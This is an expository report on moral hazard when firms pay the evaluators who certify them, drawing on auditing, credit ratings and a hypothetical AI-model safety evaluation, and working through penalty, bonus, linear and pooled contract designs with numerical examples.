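# Moral hazard in certification by evaluators paid by those they assess

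## What can go wrong when the assessed party pays the evaluator

In certification, an outside expert examines a firm or product and reports on it to people who cannot examine it themselves. Accountants audit company accounts for shareholders, rating agencies grade bonds for investors, laboratories test appliances, and a few organisations now test AI models. In many of these trades, the firm being examined chooses and pays the examiner. Economists have long asked whether the resulting certificates deserve trust. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of research on how buyers learn about quality, Dranove and Jin (2010) count this question among the field's three main theoretical issues.

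In this report, the client is the firm whose product or conduct is being assessed. The evaluator is the person or organisation that examines it and writes the report. A user is anyone who relies on the report without being able to check it, such as a customer, investor, insurer or regulator. In a client-pays arrangement, the client selects and pays the evaluator. People in the bond market call this arrangement "issuer-pays", and people in auditing call it "auditee-pays".

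### One assessment from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to sell its language model to hospitals. The hospitals and their insurer want to know whether the model meets a published safety standard. A model meets the standard if skilled testers can extract dangerous instructions from it in no more than 1 of every 100 attempts. Neither the hospitals nor the insurer can run such tests, so the developer hires an evaluator. Under their contract, the evaluator gets $400,000, six weeks, and access to the model through an interface that the developer controls, and must deliver a report at the end.

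The evaluator's staff can spend the six weeks studying this model and devising new attacks on it, or they can finish early by running an old list of attacks that every developer has long since trained its models to withstand. The finished document looks much the same either way. The developer pays and publishes the certificate, and the hospitals sign their contracts. A year later, when the evaluator has already spent the fee, an academic may find that one attempted attack in ten succeeds, or nothing may come to light at all.

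The users see a certificate and, much later, perhaps a little evidence about whether it was right. They do not see how hard the evaluator's staff worked or what the raw results were. Economists call it moral hazard when one party takes an action that others cannot observe and bears only part of any resulting harm. A careless certificate saves the evaluator money on salaries, while most of the harm falls on the hospitals, their patients and the insurer.

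### Skimping and favourable reporting

The evaluator can let its users down in two ways. It can skimp, doing less careful work than it promised, because nobody outside can see the effort. It can also report favourably, pleasing the client by giving a better result than it found. Suppose the staff worked hard and extracted dangerous instructions in six of 100 attempts. The evaluator certifies the model anyway, because the developer will need an evaluator for three more models next year.

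Accounting research has long distinguished between discovering a fault and reporting it. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) quotes the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as the probability that the auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounts and reports it. This is the probability of discovery multiplied by the probability that a discovered breach is reported. If an evaluator discovers 60% of serious faults and reports half of those, users hear of 30%. If it still reports only half, raising the discovery rate to 90% means users hear of 45%, and even perfect detection would leave them unaware of half the faults.

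Both failures turn up in complaints against real auditors. Rajgopal and his co-authors examined the alleged deficiencies in audits of 141 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had pursued, and in 153 shareholder lawsuits that courts had not dismissed. The most common allegation, in 200 cases, was that the auditor had failed to gather enough competent evidence. In 122 cases, the auditor was accused of lacking independence from the client. However, one case usually contains several allegations, nearly all the lawsuits were settled without a trial, and an auditor who is too close to a client has not necessarily hidden anything. The sample also includes only audits alleged to be deficient, so it can't show how common bad audits are.

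The distinction matters because fixing one failure may not fix the other. If the hospitals could watch the evaluator's staff and make sure that every hour went into serious testing, the skimping would stop. The evaluator would then know more precisely how badly the model had done, but it would have the same reason as before to withhold that information. If instead a regulator picked the evaluator, fixed the fee in advance and published the results directly, the evaluator would gain nothing by flattering the developer. But it could still skimp, because it would be paid the same however little it did.

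An evaluator can skimp on testing in order to produce a favourable report. If it would rather not find a problem, it can test the model where problems are unlikely. An evaluator may also do thin work because it has too little time or access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, describes assessment windows that rarely exceed a few weeks and often shrink to days, along with low limits on how many queries an evaluator may send. A user who reads a shallow report may be unable to tell whether the evaluator made too little effort or the client gave it too little time.

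### Why client-pays is common all the same

Having the users pay instead is difficult because a report is expensive to produce but can be copied for almost nothing. Suppose an assessment costs 400,000 dollars, and 500 hospitals would each gain 2,000 dollars from knowing whether the model meets the standard. Together they would gain a million dollars, but each hospital does best if the others pay and it reads the result for free, which economists call free riding. If enough hospitals reason this way, nobody commissions the assessment.

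Investors originally paid for bond ratings. John Moody sold his first ratings to them in 1909, and his competitors also sold thick manuals of ratings. In the early 1970s, the large American agencies began charging bond issuers instead. White (2009), a New York University economist, offers four possible explanations in his US Senate testimony, *Statement of Lawrence J. White*, but concedes that nobody has settled the matter. High-speed photocopiers were spreading, and the agencies may have feared that investors would copy their friends' manuals. The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 had frightened the bond market, so sound borrowers wanted someone to vouch for them, though White points out that the same fright should have made investors keener to pay as well. Financial regulations meant that issuers needed a good rating to sell to banks. The change may also have been partly accidental,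 since newspapers, too, can be funded by readers, advertisers or both.

Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, add that more firms were looking for capital, and that small and new ones struggled to get a rating unless they paid for it themselves. An unknown AI developer would be in much the same position. It has more to gain from an assessment of its model than any single hospital does.

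Access is a further reason, and for AI probably the stronger one. A bond analyst can learn something from published accounts. An evaluator who wants to know how a model behaves before release, or how its developer protects it from theft, needs the developer's permission. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers grant this access through individually negotiated contracts and have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. They also note that evaluators who hope to see the next model may feel pressure to soften their conclusions about the current one. That pressure does not depend on who pays. In the invented case, the evaluator would still want future access even if a charity covered the whole 400,000 dollars.

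There is also a theoretical case for client-pays. Stahl and Strausz find that certification makes a market more transparent when sellers buy it than when buyers do. A seller's decision about whether to get a certificate is itself informative, since buyers can wonder why a product lacks one. A certifier that sells to buyers benefits from a less transparent market, because buyers then want more inspections. In Cole and Cooley's model, payment by investors produces too little information unless something overcomes free riding. Payment by issuers is efficient if issuers have to disclose what they learn. If issuers can choose what to reveal, they buy too much information and the public sees a distorted selection of it.

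Neither result removes the problem of the evaluator who shades a report. Cole and Cooley first assume that the rating fully reveals the borrower's type, and then rely on the agencies' concern for their reputation to keep it accurate. Cooley once sat on the board of managers of Standard & Poor's, one of the agencies in question. Still, Cole and Cooley make a good point that users don't always want the truth. A regulated investor may prefer an inflated rating if it lets the investor buy a bond that the rules would otherwise forbid. A hospital that has already decided to buy the model, and needs a certificate only to satisfy its insurer, will not pay extra for a strict evaluator.

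### Making pay wait for evidence

If users cannot see the evaluator's work, they might still make the evaluator's pay depend on whether the report proves accurate. A later check is any evidence that arrives after the report and bears on its accuracy, such as an incident at a hospital or a study by an academic. It can also be a back-check, in which a second party repeats part of the assessment to test the first evaluator. In the finance literature of the 1980s, evaluators are "screening agents" and later checks are "noisy ex post monitors". *Moral Hazard and Information Sharing* (Millon and Thakor, 1985) uses the second phrase for the evidence on which its agents' pay depends.

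"Noisy" here means that the check can be wrong about the evaluator. A careful report may look bad later because someone invented a new attack or the developer changed the model after the tests, and a careless report may look fine because nobody ever attacked the model.

Suppose the contract holds back part of the fee for two years, and the evaluator forfeits it if later evidence contradicts the certificate. Suppose also that such evidence emerges for one in ten careful reports and three in ten skimped ones, and that skimping saves 60,000 dollars in staff time. With 200,000 dollars held back, skimping adds an average of 40,000 dollars in forfeits, which is less than it saves. Careful work becomes more profitable only if the amount held back exceeds 300,000 dollars, three quarters of the whole fee.

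At 300,000 dollars, a careful evaluator still loses an average of 30,000 per contract to bad luck, and will want at least that much added to the fee. Most people and small organisations are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average, so this evaluator may ask for 50,000 instead. The additional 20,000 is a risk premium. It compensates the evaluator for accepting pay that depends partly on luck, and does not fund any additional testing.

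Limited liability restricts this approach because an evaluator cannot lose more than it owns. If faults in a model surface so rarely that skimping raises the chance of contradiction by one percentage point instead of twenty, the evaluator would need more than $6 million at stake to deter it from skimping to save the same $60,000. An evaluator that owns only $2 million cannot credibly promise to pay that much, even if its contract requires it.

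A holdback large enough to make an evaluator test thoroughly may still be too small to make it report a bad result honestly. In the earlier example, staff extracted dangerous instructions in six attempts out of 100. If later evidence has a six in ten chance of exposing a false certificate, hiding that result costs the evaluator an average of 180,000 dollars in forfeits. Reporting it costs 300,000 dollars if the developer would respond by taking its next three models elsewhere, each worth 100,000 dollars in profit to the evaluator, so the evaluator earns more by certifying. Raising the penalty would help, up to the limit of what the evaluator owns, and so would having someone other than the developer choose the next evaluator. Such penalties also give evaluators a reason to refuse models that deserve certificates. An evaluator that refuses every certificate never forfeits anything, and a model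 that fails may never reach a hospital, in which case no later evidence will expose a mistaken refusal.

### Two meanings of diversification

Writers on this subject recommend diversification for two quite separate purposes.

Under pooled pay, five evaluators, each assessing a different model, could put their held-back fees into a common pot and divide whatever is not forfeited. If their luck is independent, a careful evaluator's chance of losing the entire holdback falls from one in ten to one in 100,000, so the risk premium should shrink. But each member now bears only a fifth of the loss from its own contradicted reports. In the example above, skimping would cost it 12,000 dollars on average and still save 60,000. Pooling therefore weakens the reason to work unless the members can see and enforce one another's effort, which is called mutual observation.

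Ramakrishnan and Thakor (1984), in *Information Reliability and a Theory of Financial Intermediation*, ask when producers of possibly unreliable information gain by forming coalitions. A year later, Millon and Thakor concluded that spreading risk alone does not justify forming a group, even when its members are risk-averse and the later checks on them are independent. Their second reason for forming one is information sharing, where a finding from one assessment makes others cheaper or better. For example, an attack that works on one developer's model is worth trying on the next developer's.

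In the other meaning, several evaluators assess the same model and the hospitals use all the reports as evidence. American financial regulation has long relied on this idea. As Cole and Cooley recount, a 1936 rule barred banks from holding bonds unless at least two agencies had rated them investment grade, and a 1991 rule limited money market funds to securities with high ratings from at least two.

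How much this helps depends on who controls the reports. Suppose three honest evaluators each have a one-in-five chance of mistakenly passing a model that should fail, and their mistakes are independent. If the hospitals insist on three passes, the bad model gets through less than 1% of the time. If the developer can commission all three reports and publish whichever it likes best, the bad model gets through 49% of the time. This is called shopping, and it works even when every evaluator is honest. White makes the same point about bonds, citing a model by the economists Skreta and Veldkamp in which raters who are right on average still produce optimistic ratings, because issuers pick the most generous estimate.

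Correlated errors undermine both kinds of diversification. If all the evaluators use the same flawed set of test attacks, members of a pool lose their holdbacks at the same time, and hospitals learn little more from three passes than from one. The two kinds can also conflict. If five evaluators merge into one firm, they pool their pay, but a hospital looking for a second opinion has four fewer evaluators to choose from.

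## Theory of paying one evaluator by later evidence

The simplest version of the problem has one evaluator, one contract, and one later event that either happens or does not. Duke University's *Illustration of moral hazard* (2025), a set of lecture slides, gives the standard form, in which an agent privately chooses high or low effort, the outcome is good or bad, and high effort makes the good outcome more likely. For an evaluator, high effort means doing the careful assessment it promised, and low effort means skimping. The bad outcome is a failure of the certified product that contradicts the certificate.

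### The smallest penalty that deters skimping

Let careful work cost the evaluator c more than skimping, and let it lower the chance of a later failure by d, from q + d to q. The evaluator receives a fixed fee F and pays a penalty P if a failure occurs. On average it keeps F − c − qP if it works carefully and F − (q + d)P if it skimps. Careful work is at least as profitable when dP ≥ c, which means

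P ≥ c/d.

The $300,000 holdback in the hospital example came from this rule, with c at $60,000 and d at 20 percentage points. The fee F does not appear in the condition because the evaluator collects it whether or not it does the work. A higher fee makes the contract more attractive to sign, but it does not make the evaluator take more care.

Serious failures are usually much rarer than in that example. Suppose careful testing costs $200,000 and lowers the chance of a serious failure from 3% to 1%, so that d is 2 percentage points. The penalty must then be at least $10 million, fifty times the cost of the testing, because skimping causes an extra failure only one time in fifty.

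Even this assumes that users can trace every failure to the assessment. A hospital may know that a patient was harmed without learning that the language model contributed. If users can trace only a quarter of failures to the assessment, skimping raises the chance of a penalty by half a percentage point, so the penalty must be at least $40 million.

The ratio c/d is also the amount of harm a failure must exceed for careful work to be worth its cost. If careful work costs $200,000 and lowers the probability of failure by two percentage points, it is worth doing only if a failure does more than $10 million of harm. An evaluator that had to pay for all the harm would therefore have enough reason to be careful whenever care was worth its cost, as long as users traced every failure. If they traced only a quarter of failures, the evaluator would have to pay four times the harm from each traced failure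 to have the same incentive.

The condition also assumes that the evaluator cares only about its average payoff. A risk-averse evaluator would respond to a somewhat smaller penalty but would charge more to bear the risk.

### When the evaluator cannot pay the penalty

Limited liability caps the penalty at W, what the evaluator owns after paying its staff. A penalty can therefore secure careful work only if W ≥ c/d, where c is the money saved by skimping and d is how much skimping raises the probability of the penalty. If W is $2 million and d is 0.02, skimping adds at most $40,000 to the expected penalty, so the evaluator will skimp whenever doing so saves more than $40,000.

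The incentive depends only on the gap between pay after a good outcome and pay after a bad one, so a bonus for no failure can replace a penalty for failure. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, shows how much more the bonus can cost, using a game about a corporation and an executive who could earn 5 elsewhere. Effort costs the executive 10 and raises the chance of a high profit from 50% to 90%, so the gap in his wage must be at least 25, which is 10 divided by 0.4. If he could pay a penalty, the corporation could pay him 55 after a high profit and charge him 345 after a low one, leaving him 5 on average after the cost of effort. He has no money to pay it, so the cheapest contract that induces effort pays him nothing after a low profit and 25 after a high one, leaving him 12.5 on average.

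The corporation in this game still gains from paying the bonus, because effort is so productive: it keeps 337.5 on average, against 195 if it pays a low wage and accepts low effort. An evaluator's effort changes the outcome much less often, and the excess pay grows accordingly. To match the $10 million penalty, users would have to promise $10 million if no failure came to light. A careful evaluator would collect it 99% of the time. The two contracts give the same reason to work, but their prices are very different:

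- With the penalty, a fee of $300,000 covers the careful evaluator's costs: $200,000 for the work and $100,000 for the one chance in a hundred of losing $10 million.
- With the bonus, users pay $9.9 million on average for the same $200,000 of work.

If the evaluator can put $2 million of its own money at risk, the bonus falls to $8 million and the excess pay falls from $9.7 million to $7.7 million. In general, the excess is (1 − q)c/d − W − c when this is positive.

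Self-interested users might reasonably refuse to pay $9.9 million for careful work. It prevents a failure in one product out of fifty, so the payment makes sense only if a failure would cost them more than $495 million. If they could watch the evaluator work, the threshold would be $10 million. When a failure would cost between $10 million and $495 million, careful testing is worth its cost, but users won't buy it from an evaluator that owns nothing.

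*Moral Hazard* (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2016), a review of the theory, covers a case in which the agent can choose any level of effort rather than just two. Effort sets the probability of success, each further increase is harder for the agent than the last, and the agent has limited liability, meaning its pay cannot be negative. If the agent has poor alternatives elsewhere, the principal, who hires the agent, offers a bonus of half the value of a success. A larger bonus would bring more effort, but the principal would also have to pay it for successes that would have happened anyway. The agent therefore makes less effort than the principal would order if it could see the work, but still keeps a third of the joint gain. Limited liability thus leads to some mixture of worse work and excess pay, which the contract's designer chooses.

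A third party can sometimes put up the missing money. Rasmusen cites the builders of San Francisco's BART subway, who had to post performance bonds for the full value of their contracts. He reports that surety companies generally bond a contractor for 5 to 20 times its net worth, at 0.6% of the bond per year. An evaluator worth $2 million could then get a bond of $10 million to $40 million, which is the range needed here, and a $10 million bond would cost $60,000 a year. But the bond compensates the users without necessarily making the evaluator more careful. If the surety pays $8 million of a $10 million claim and can't recover it, the evaluator still has only $2 million to lose. To change that, the surety would need to inspect the evaluator's work itself, or refuse to bond it again after a claim. Surety companies can judge whether a contractor is likely to finish a railway, but it is less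 clear whether they could judge an evaluator's testing.

Excess pay has a further drawback when the developer selects the evaluator. Rasmusen points out that executives would line up for a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere. Evaluators would too, and the developer would choose among them. The fear of losing well-paid future work can replace part of a contractual penalty, as it does when an evaluator guards its reputation, but only if evaluators lose contracts for bad work. If they lose contracts for reporting results that are bad for the developer, a bonus meant to prevent skimping gives them a stronger motive to report favourably.

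### Pay that rises and falls with a score

A back-check can produce more than a verdict of failure or no failure. It might also score how well the first report holds up. Call the score s. Careful work raises its average by m, and luck and measurement error scatter it around that average with variance v. The evaluator's pay is

w = a + bs,

where a is a fixed amount and b is the extra pay for each point of score. Careful work adds bm to average pay and costs c, so the evaluator does it if b is at least c/m. This is the penalty condition again, with the change in the average score in place of the change in the chance of failure.

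The scatter in the score passes into pay, multiplied by b, so the variance of pay is b²v. The usual model of risk aversion assigns the evaluator a number r, which is larger the more it dislikes uncertainty, and assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. A gamble is then worth its average minus half of r times its variance. The evaluator needs that deduction added to its pay before it will sign, so

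risk premium = ½ r b² v.

In thousands of dollars, let c be 200, m be 1, v be 4 and r be 0.0005. The smallest b that works is 200. The variance of pay is then 200² × 4, or 160,000, and the risk premium is half of 0.0005 × 160,000, or $40,000. Users must therefore pay $240,000 on average for work that costs $200,000.

The fixed part, a, is only $40,000 if a skimped report scores zero on average. With these numbers, pay has a standard deviation of $400,000, and an evaluator owes its users money whenever its score is under −0.2. This happens to a careful evaluator about 27% of the time. If the evaluator cannot pay, users have to raise a or cap the losses, which brings back the excess pay from the bonus contract.

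The premium rises in proportion to the variance:

| Variance of the score's errors | Standard deviation of pay | Risk premium | Average pay needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $10,000 | $210,000 |
| 4 | $400,000 | $40,000 | $240,000 |
| 16 | $800,000 | $160,000 | $360,000 |
| 64 | $1,600,000 | $640,000 | $840,000 |

If careful work is worth $300,000 to the users, they should buy it in the first two rows but not in the last two. Substituting c/m for b gives a premium of rc²v/2m². The premium therefore falls to a quarter if the check responds twice as strongly to careful work, and rises fourfold if the assessment costs twice as much.

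With only two levels of effort, users must either pay the whole premium or do without careful work. If the evaluator can choose any level, users can pay a smaller premium for less careful work. The noisier the evidence, the less the evaluator's pay should depend on it, and the less careful the work will be. In Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo's version, the best share of the result to give the agent is 1/(1 + rkv), where r is the agent's risk aversion, k measures how quickly effort becomes costly, and v is the variance of the noise. When rkv equals 1, the agent gets half the result and supplies half the effort it would supply without noise. If the variance then quadruples, both fractions fall to a fifth.

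### Which evidence belongs in the contract

Bengt Holmström derived a general rule for using evidence to set pay, which he explains in *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). The best contract pays the agent more for outcomes that are more likely after high effort than after low effort, and less for outcomes that are more likely after low effort. The adjustment grows with the strength of the evidence. This rule explains why the $10 million bonus was poor value. With failure rates of 1% after careful work and 3% after skimping, a failure is three times as likely after skimping, but an absence of failure is only about 1.02 times as likely after careful work. The bonus therefore rewards something that nearly always happens anyway.

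In the extreme case, some outcomes cannot occur if the agent has done its job, so users can penalize them heavily without putting a careful agent at risk. An assessment contract could come close to this by listing 500 attacks that the evaluator must run. If one of them later works on the unchanged model every time anyone tries it, the evaluator almost certainly never ran it. But the contract then rewards only the listed attacks, and much of an evaluator's value may lie in thinking of new ones.

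Under Holmström's informativeness principle, an additional signal improves the contract if and only if it adds information about what the agent did, so noise alone is no reason to leave a signal out. In the linear example, averaging four back-checks with independent errors would cut the variance from 4 to 1 and the premium from $40,000 to $10,000. The three extra checks would be worth buying at up to $10,000 each. If half the variance of a single check came from an error that all the checks shared, such as a faulty scoring rule, no number of checks would bring the premium below $20,000.

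The principle also implies that pay should not depend on evidence that adds no information about the evaluator's work. Holmström's example is burglary insurance. If precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the burglar takes, the customer should pay a fixed deductible and the insurer should cover the rest, however large. Similarly, if careful testing affects whether a medical model fails but not how many patients are using it that day, a penalty that grows with the number of patients harmed adds to the evaluator's risk without providing more information about its work. This counts against the earlier argument for making evaluators pay for the harm. Full liability gives the right incentive on average, but a risk-averse evaluator will charge for bearing the random variation in how many patients a failure harms.

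Comparing evaluators' results can help to separate luck from carelessness. If a new attack defeats every certified model in the same month, one model's failure is weak evidence that its evaluator was careless, and the contract should allow for that. Contracts often omit such comparisons. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* notes that many companies do not adjust their chief executives' bonuses for rival firms' performance, so oil executives prosper when the oil price rises. Holmström also argues that pay should wait for information that arrives late, and that the waiting periods attached to executives' shares may still be too short.

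His lecture is nonetheless largely a warning against strong financial incentives. Agents usually have several tasks, and pay tied to the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo model a case in which the principal can measure only the first of two tasks, the agent has some motivation of its own to do the second, and effort on either task makes the other harder. If that interference is half as strong as the model allows, the agent should receive only half the result of the first task, even when the measurement is perfect. An AI evaluator could be in this position. Outsiders can test a released model for dangerous answers, but they rarely learn whether the evaluator looked hard at the developer's protection against theft. If missed attacks carried heavy penalties, the evaluator would move staff away from the security review.

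### Who orders the assessment

So far, the users who want careful work have set the contract and paid the evaluator. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2016) also considers contracts set by others. In its model, investors use a rating to decide whether to finance a firm, and the rating's quality depends on effort by the agency that nobody else can see. The paper works out the best way to pay the agency when the firm, investors, or a planner acting for society as a whole orders the rating. Because effort is hidden, the fee has to depend on how things turn out.

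A small invented case shows what such a fee looks like. Half of all models are safe. Within two years of certification, 10% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones fail. Careful testing costs $200,000 and tells the two kinds apart, while an evaluator that skimps learns nothing. The evaluator owns nothing, so the lowest possible payment is zero. The cheapest fee that makes careful work worthwhile is then:

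- $1.6 million if the evaluator certifies the model and no failure follows;
- nothing if it certifies the model and a failure follows;
- $1.04 million if it refuses the certificate.

The evaluator must be paid for refusing, because otherwise it would certify every model for the chance of a fee. This payment can't depend on later evidence, since a refused model produces none. With these fees, an evaluator that skimps makes $1.04 million on average, whether it certifies everything or refuses everything. A careful one collects $1.24 million on average and spends $200,000, which leaves it the same amount. Any smaller fees would lead it to skimp.

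Kashyap and Kovrijnykh find that ratings contain more errors when the firm orders them than when investors do, and that both arrangements produce more errors than is best for society. Limited liability may explain the second result. It lets the agency earn excess pay, which a planner can treat as a transfer within society. A firm or an investor has to pay it, and so has a reason to settle for less careful work. But greater accuracy is not enough reason to have investors pay, because they also order ratings more often than the firm or a planner would, and some of those ratings are not worth having. The result also qualifies Cole and Cooley's case for payment by issuers, because disclosure by the issuer is no longer enough once the agency can skimp on its work.

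Paying by results can also discourage corrections. In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, the best contract trades off incentives for the first rating against incentives for later revisions, and it makes the agency slow to acknowledge mistakes. An evaluator that discovers in the second year that it passed a dangerous model has a similar reason to delay saying so if that would cost it $1.6 million.

The errors in their basic model come from too little effort, because the agency is assumed to report honestly whatever it found. The ranking of firm, investors and planner therefore reflects how much skimping each arrangement allows. Under the invented fees, the assumption of honesty can fail. An evaluator that has tested carefully and found a developer's model unsafe gets $1.04 million for refusing to certify it. If it certifies the model anyway, it has a 40% chance of $1.6 million, or $640,000 on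 average. Refusing pays $400,000 more on average, provided that the evaluator has no other dealings with the developer. But every contract on these terms leaves the evaluator $1.04 million above its costs, so if a refusal would lose it even one future contract from the same developer, it does better to certify.

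## Theory of grouping evaluators: shared risk and shared information

An evaluator whose pay depends on a noisy later check charges extra for the risk. People usually spread this kind of risk, as insurers and professional partnerships do. If evaluators could share it, users might get the same careful work for less money. Two finance papers from the 1980s examined this possibility for agents who investigate firms on behalf of investors.

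### Screening agents and their coalitions

Both papers start from a firm that knows more about its own value than investors do. A screening agent can investigate the firm and report on it, but the report may be unreliable. In 1984, Ramakrishnan and Thakor used this problem to explain why financial intermediaries exist. The usual explanation had been transaction costs, since one institution can search for investments and write contracts more cheaply than thousands of savers can. In Ramakrishnan and Thakor's model, intermediaries make people better off even without such costs, as long as firms know more than investors and the information that would close the gap might be unreliable. Bhattacharya, Boot and Thakor (1995), in *The Economics of Bank Regulation*, trace the argument to a failure in the market for information, where a lone seller struggles to convince buyers that it did the work.

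Millon and Thakor call a group of screening agents an information gathering agency. They find that shared risk alone does not justify forming one. This seems odd at first, because risk-averse people with independent risks should gain the most from pooling them.

The most likely explanation is that agents can observe something about one another. If luck affects two evaluators' checks independently, one evaluator's score gives no information about the other's effort. Prescott and Townsend (2000), in *Inequality, Risk Sharing, and the Boundaries of Collective Organizations*, note that one agent's pay should not then depend on the other's results, provided that whoever hires them is risk-neutral. The best individual contract already leaves each evaluator with only the risk needed to motivate effort. If two evaluators privately agree to split their pay, they insure each other against the remaining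 bad luck and also against the consequences of skimping on their checks.

In *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*, Itoh (1991) draws the same conclusion from several later papers, including Ramakrishnan and Thakor (1991). The most important factor is whether agents can monitor one another. If they see nothing that their employer cannot see, the employer gains nothing from letting them cooperate. If they see one another's effort perfectly, the employer benefits from cooperation even when agents cannot help with one another's tasks and chance affects each agent's results independently. On this reading, the two 1980s results are consistent, because a coalition can gain from sharing risk if its members can observe one another's work, but diversification does not justify a group if they cannot.

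### Pooled pay with and without mutual observation

Extending the linear contract for a single evaluator to a group illustrates the mechanism, although neither 1980s paper uses this model. In this example, a careful assessment costs $200,000 and adds one point to the average score, users pay $200,000 per point, and a lone evaluator charges a risk premium of $40,000.

If four such evaluators, each assessing a different model, pool their score-related pay and divide it equally, a member that tests carefully adds $200,000 to the pool but gets back only $50,000. Careful testing costs it $200,000, so it skimps. The other three have the same incentive, so pooling spreads the evaluators' risk but leaves users with no careful testing.

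Users could raise the reward to $800,000 per point, so that each member's quarter share is again $200,000 for each point its own effort adds. But each member would also gain or lose $200,000 for every point that luck adds to or subtracts from the other three scores. It would then bear four risks of the original size, which would raise its premium from $40,000 to $160,000.

The result changes if the members can see one another's effort and enforce a promise to work, because they then choose effort as a group. A careful assessment costs the group $200,000 and brings it $200,000, so the original rate is enough. Each member holds a quarter of each of four independent gambles, so good and bad luck partly cancel and the premium falls to $10,000 each.

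If R is the premium of a lone evaluator and n is the number of members, the premium per member is

- nR without mutual observation;
- R/n with mutual observation.

When evaluators can observe one another, pooling can bring the price of an assessment below the most that users will pay. If the errors have four times the variance, a lone evaluator needs $360,000 per assessment, more than the $300,000 at which users value careful work, but a group of four needs only $240,000 per assessment. Pooling also makes limited liability less of a problem. With the original variance, it lowers the chance that a careful evaluator ends up owing its users money from about 27% to about 15%.

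Seeing each other's effort does not by itself stop members from skimping. A member that skimps saves $200,000 and loses $50,000 of shared pay, so it gains $150,000 at the expense of the other three. To deter this, they need a way to impose a penalty of at least that much. Prescott and Townsend assume that members can enforce all their internal agreements perfectly and at no cost. Itoh cites Levine and Tyson's argument that people who work side by side see how one member's shirking hurts the rest and apply social pressure.

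The threat of expulsion might also deter skimping. Suppose the group charges users the lone evaluator's price and keeps the $30,000 it saves on each assessment. If the group always notices skimping, the threat deters any member that expects at least five more assessments with the group, or at least ten if the group notices only half the time. Competition weakens the threat because members lose less when they are expelled from a group that has to pass the saving on to users.

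Mutual observation also costs money. Bhattacharya, Boot and Thakor describe a type of coalition whose members all check one another, so that the cost rises with n(n − 1). Two members need two such checks, four need 12, and 20 need 380. In the linear example, let each member spend $2,000 on watching each of the others. The premium and the cost of watching then add up as follows:

| Members | Risk premium each | Cost of watching each | Total each |
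|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $22,000 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $6,000 | $16,000 |
| 5 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| 10 | $4,000 | $18,000 | $22,000 |
| 20 | $2,000 | $38,000 | $40,000 |

The best group has four or five members, and a group of 20 is no better than working alone. A larger organisation could avoid most of these checks by appointing a few supervisors, but somebody would then have to make sure the supervisors do their work.

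### Correlated errors and relative pay

So far each evaluator's luck has been independent. Pooling gives no protection against bad luck that strikes every member at once. Let ρ be the correlation between any two evaluators' errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. With mutual observation, the premium per member becomes

R × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

With a correlation of 0.5, the premium in a group of four is $25,000 per member instead of $10,000. Each added member lowers the premium by less than the one before. It would still be $20,200 in a group of 100, and no group can get it below $20,000, because half of the variance comes from luck that all the members share.

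However, the correlation that undermines pooling also makes it useful to compare evaluators. Users can raise an evaluator's pay when its own score is higher and lower it when the others' scores are higher. Economists call this relative performance pay. Its extreme form is a tournament, in which pay depends only on rank.

With a correlation of 0.5 and four evaluators, the best linear contract of this kind pays an evaluator $200,000 for each point of its own score and deducts $50,000 for each point that each of the other three scores. Its own effort still earns $200,000. The deductions cancel part of the shared luck, so the premium falls from $40,000 to $25,000, the same as under pooled pay. At other correlations one arrangement is clearly cheaper:

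| Correlation of errors | Premium under pooled pay with mutual observation | Premium under relative pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| 0.25 | $17,500 | $35,000 |
| 0.5 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 0.75 | $32,500 | $13,000 |
| 0.9 | $37,000 | $5,300 |

Users can't simply combine the two. Pooled pay works by making members gain from one another's good results, and relative pay makes them lose.

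In this illustration the crossing point is 0.5 for a group of any size. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom derived a cut-off of this kind in 1990, and Itoh reports it. When agents can monitor one another perfectly, the employer does better to allow side agreements between them if the correlation is below the cut-off, and to prevent such agreements if it is above. Ramakrishnan and Thakor's 1991 paper has a related result in a different model.

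The choice between the two arrangements depends on more than the correlation. Prescott and Townsend compare them without assuming that the agents have equal bargaining power. They find that groups are more likely to be better when bargaining power within the group is very unequal and, with some exceptions, when the members are poor relative to the outsider who hires them. A calculation for four identical evaluators can't show either effect.

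The users can also partly control the correlation by choosing who performs the later checks. Baldenius, Melumad and Ziv, in *Monitoring in Multiagent Organizations*, study how a firm should assign monitors to workers. If one monitor's signals are positively correlated, the firm does best to spread that monitor's attention over several workers, because it can then make better use of relative performance pay.

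In the linear example, two evaluators each get two back-checks, and there are two checkers. Each check has an error variance of 4, half of which comes from the checker's own standards, so a strict checker is strict with everyone. If one checker does both of an evaluator's checks, the average score has a variance of 3 and the premium is $30,000. If each checker checks both evaluators once, one checker's strictness may offset the other's leniency, and the premium falls to $20,000. Because both evaluators then face the same two checkers, users can also compare the evaluators' scores, which lowers the premium to $15,000 with no extra checks.

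### Sharing the work and the findings

Millon and Thakor's second reason for forming a group is that its members can share information. Some of the work in an assessment applies only to the model being assessed, but other work, such as building a test environment or devising a new line of attack, may be useful for every model. Suppose $120,000 of each $200,000 assessment is common work and $80,000 is specific to one model. Four evaluators working separately on one assessment each spend $800,000 in total. If they do the common work once and share it, they spend $120,000 plus four times $80,000, or $440,000, which lowers the cost per assessment from $200,000 to $110,000. With ten assessments it would be $92,000, and it can never fall below the $80,000 of model-specific work.

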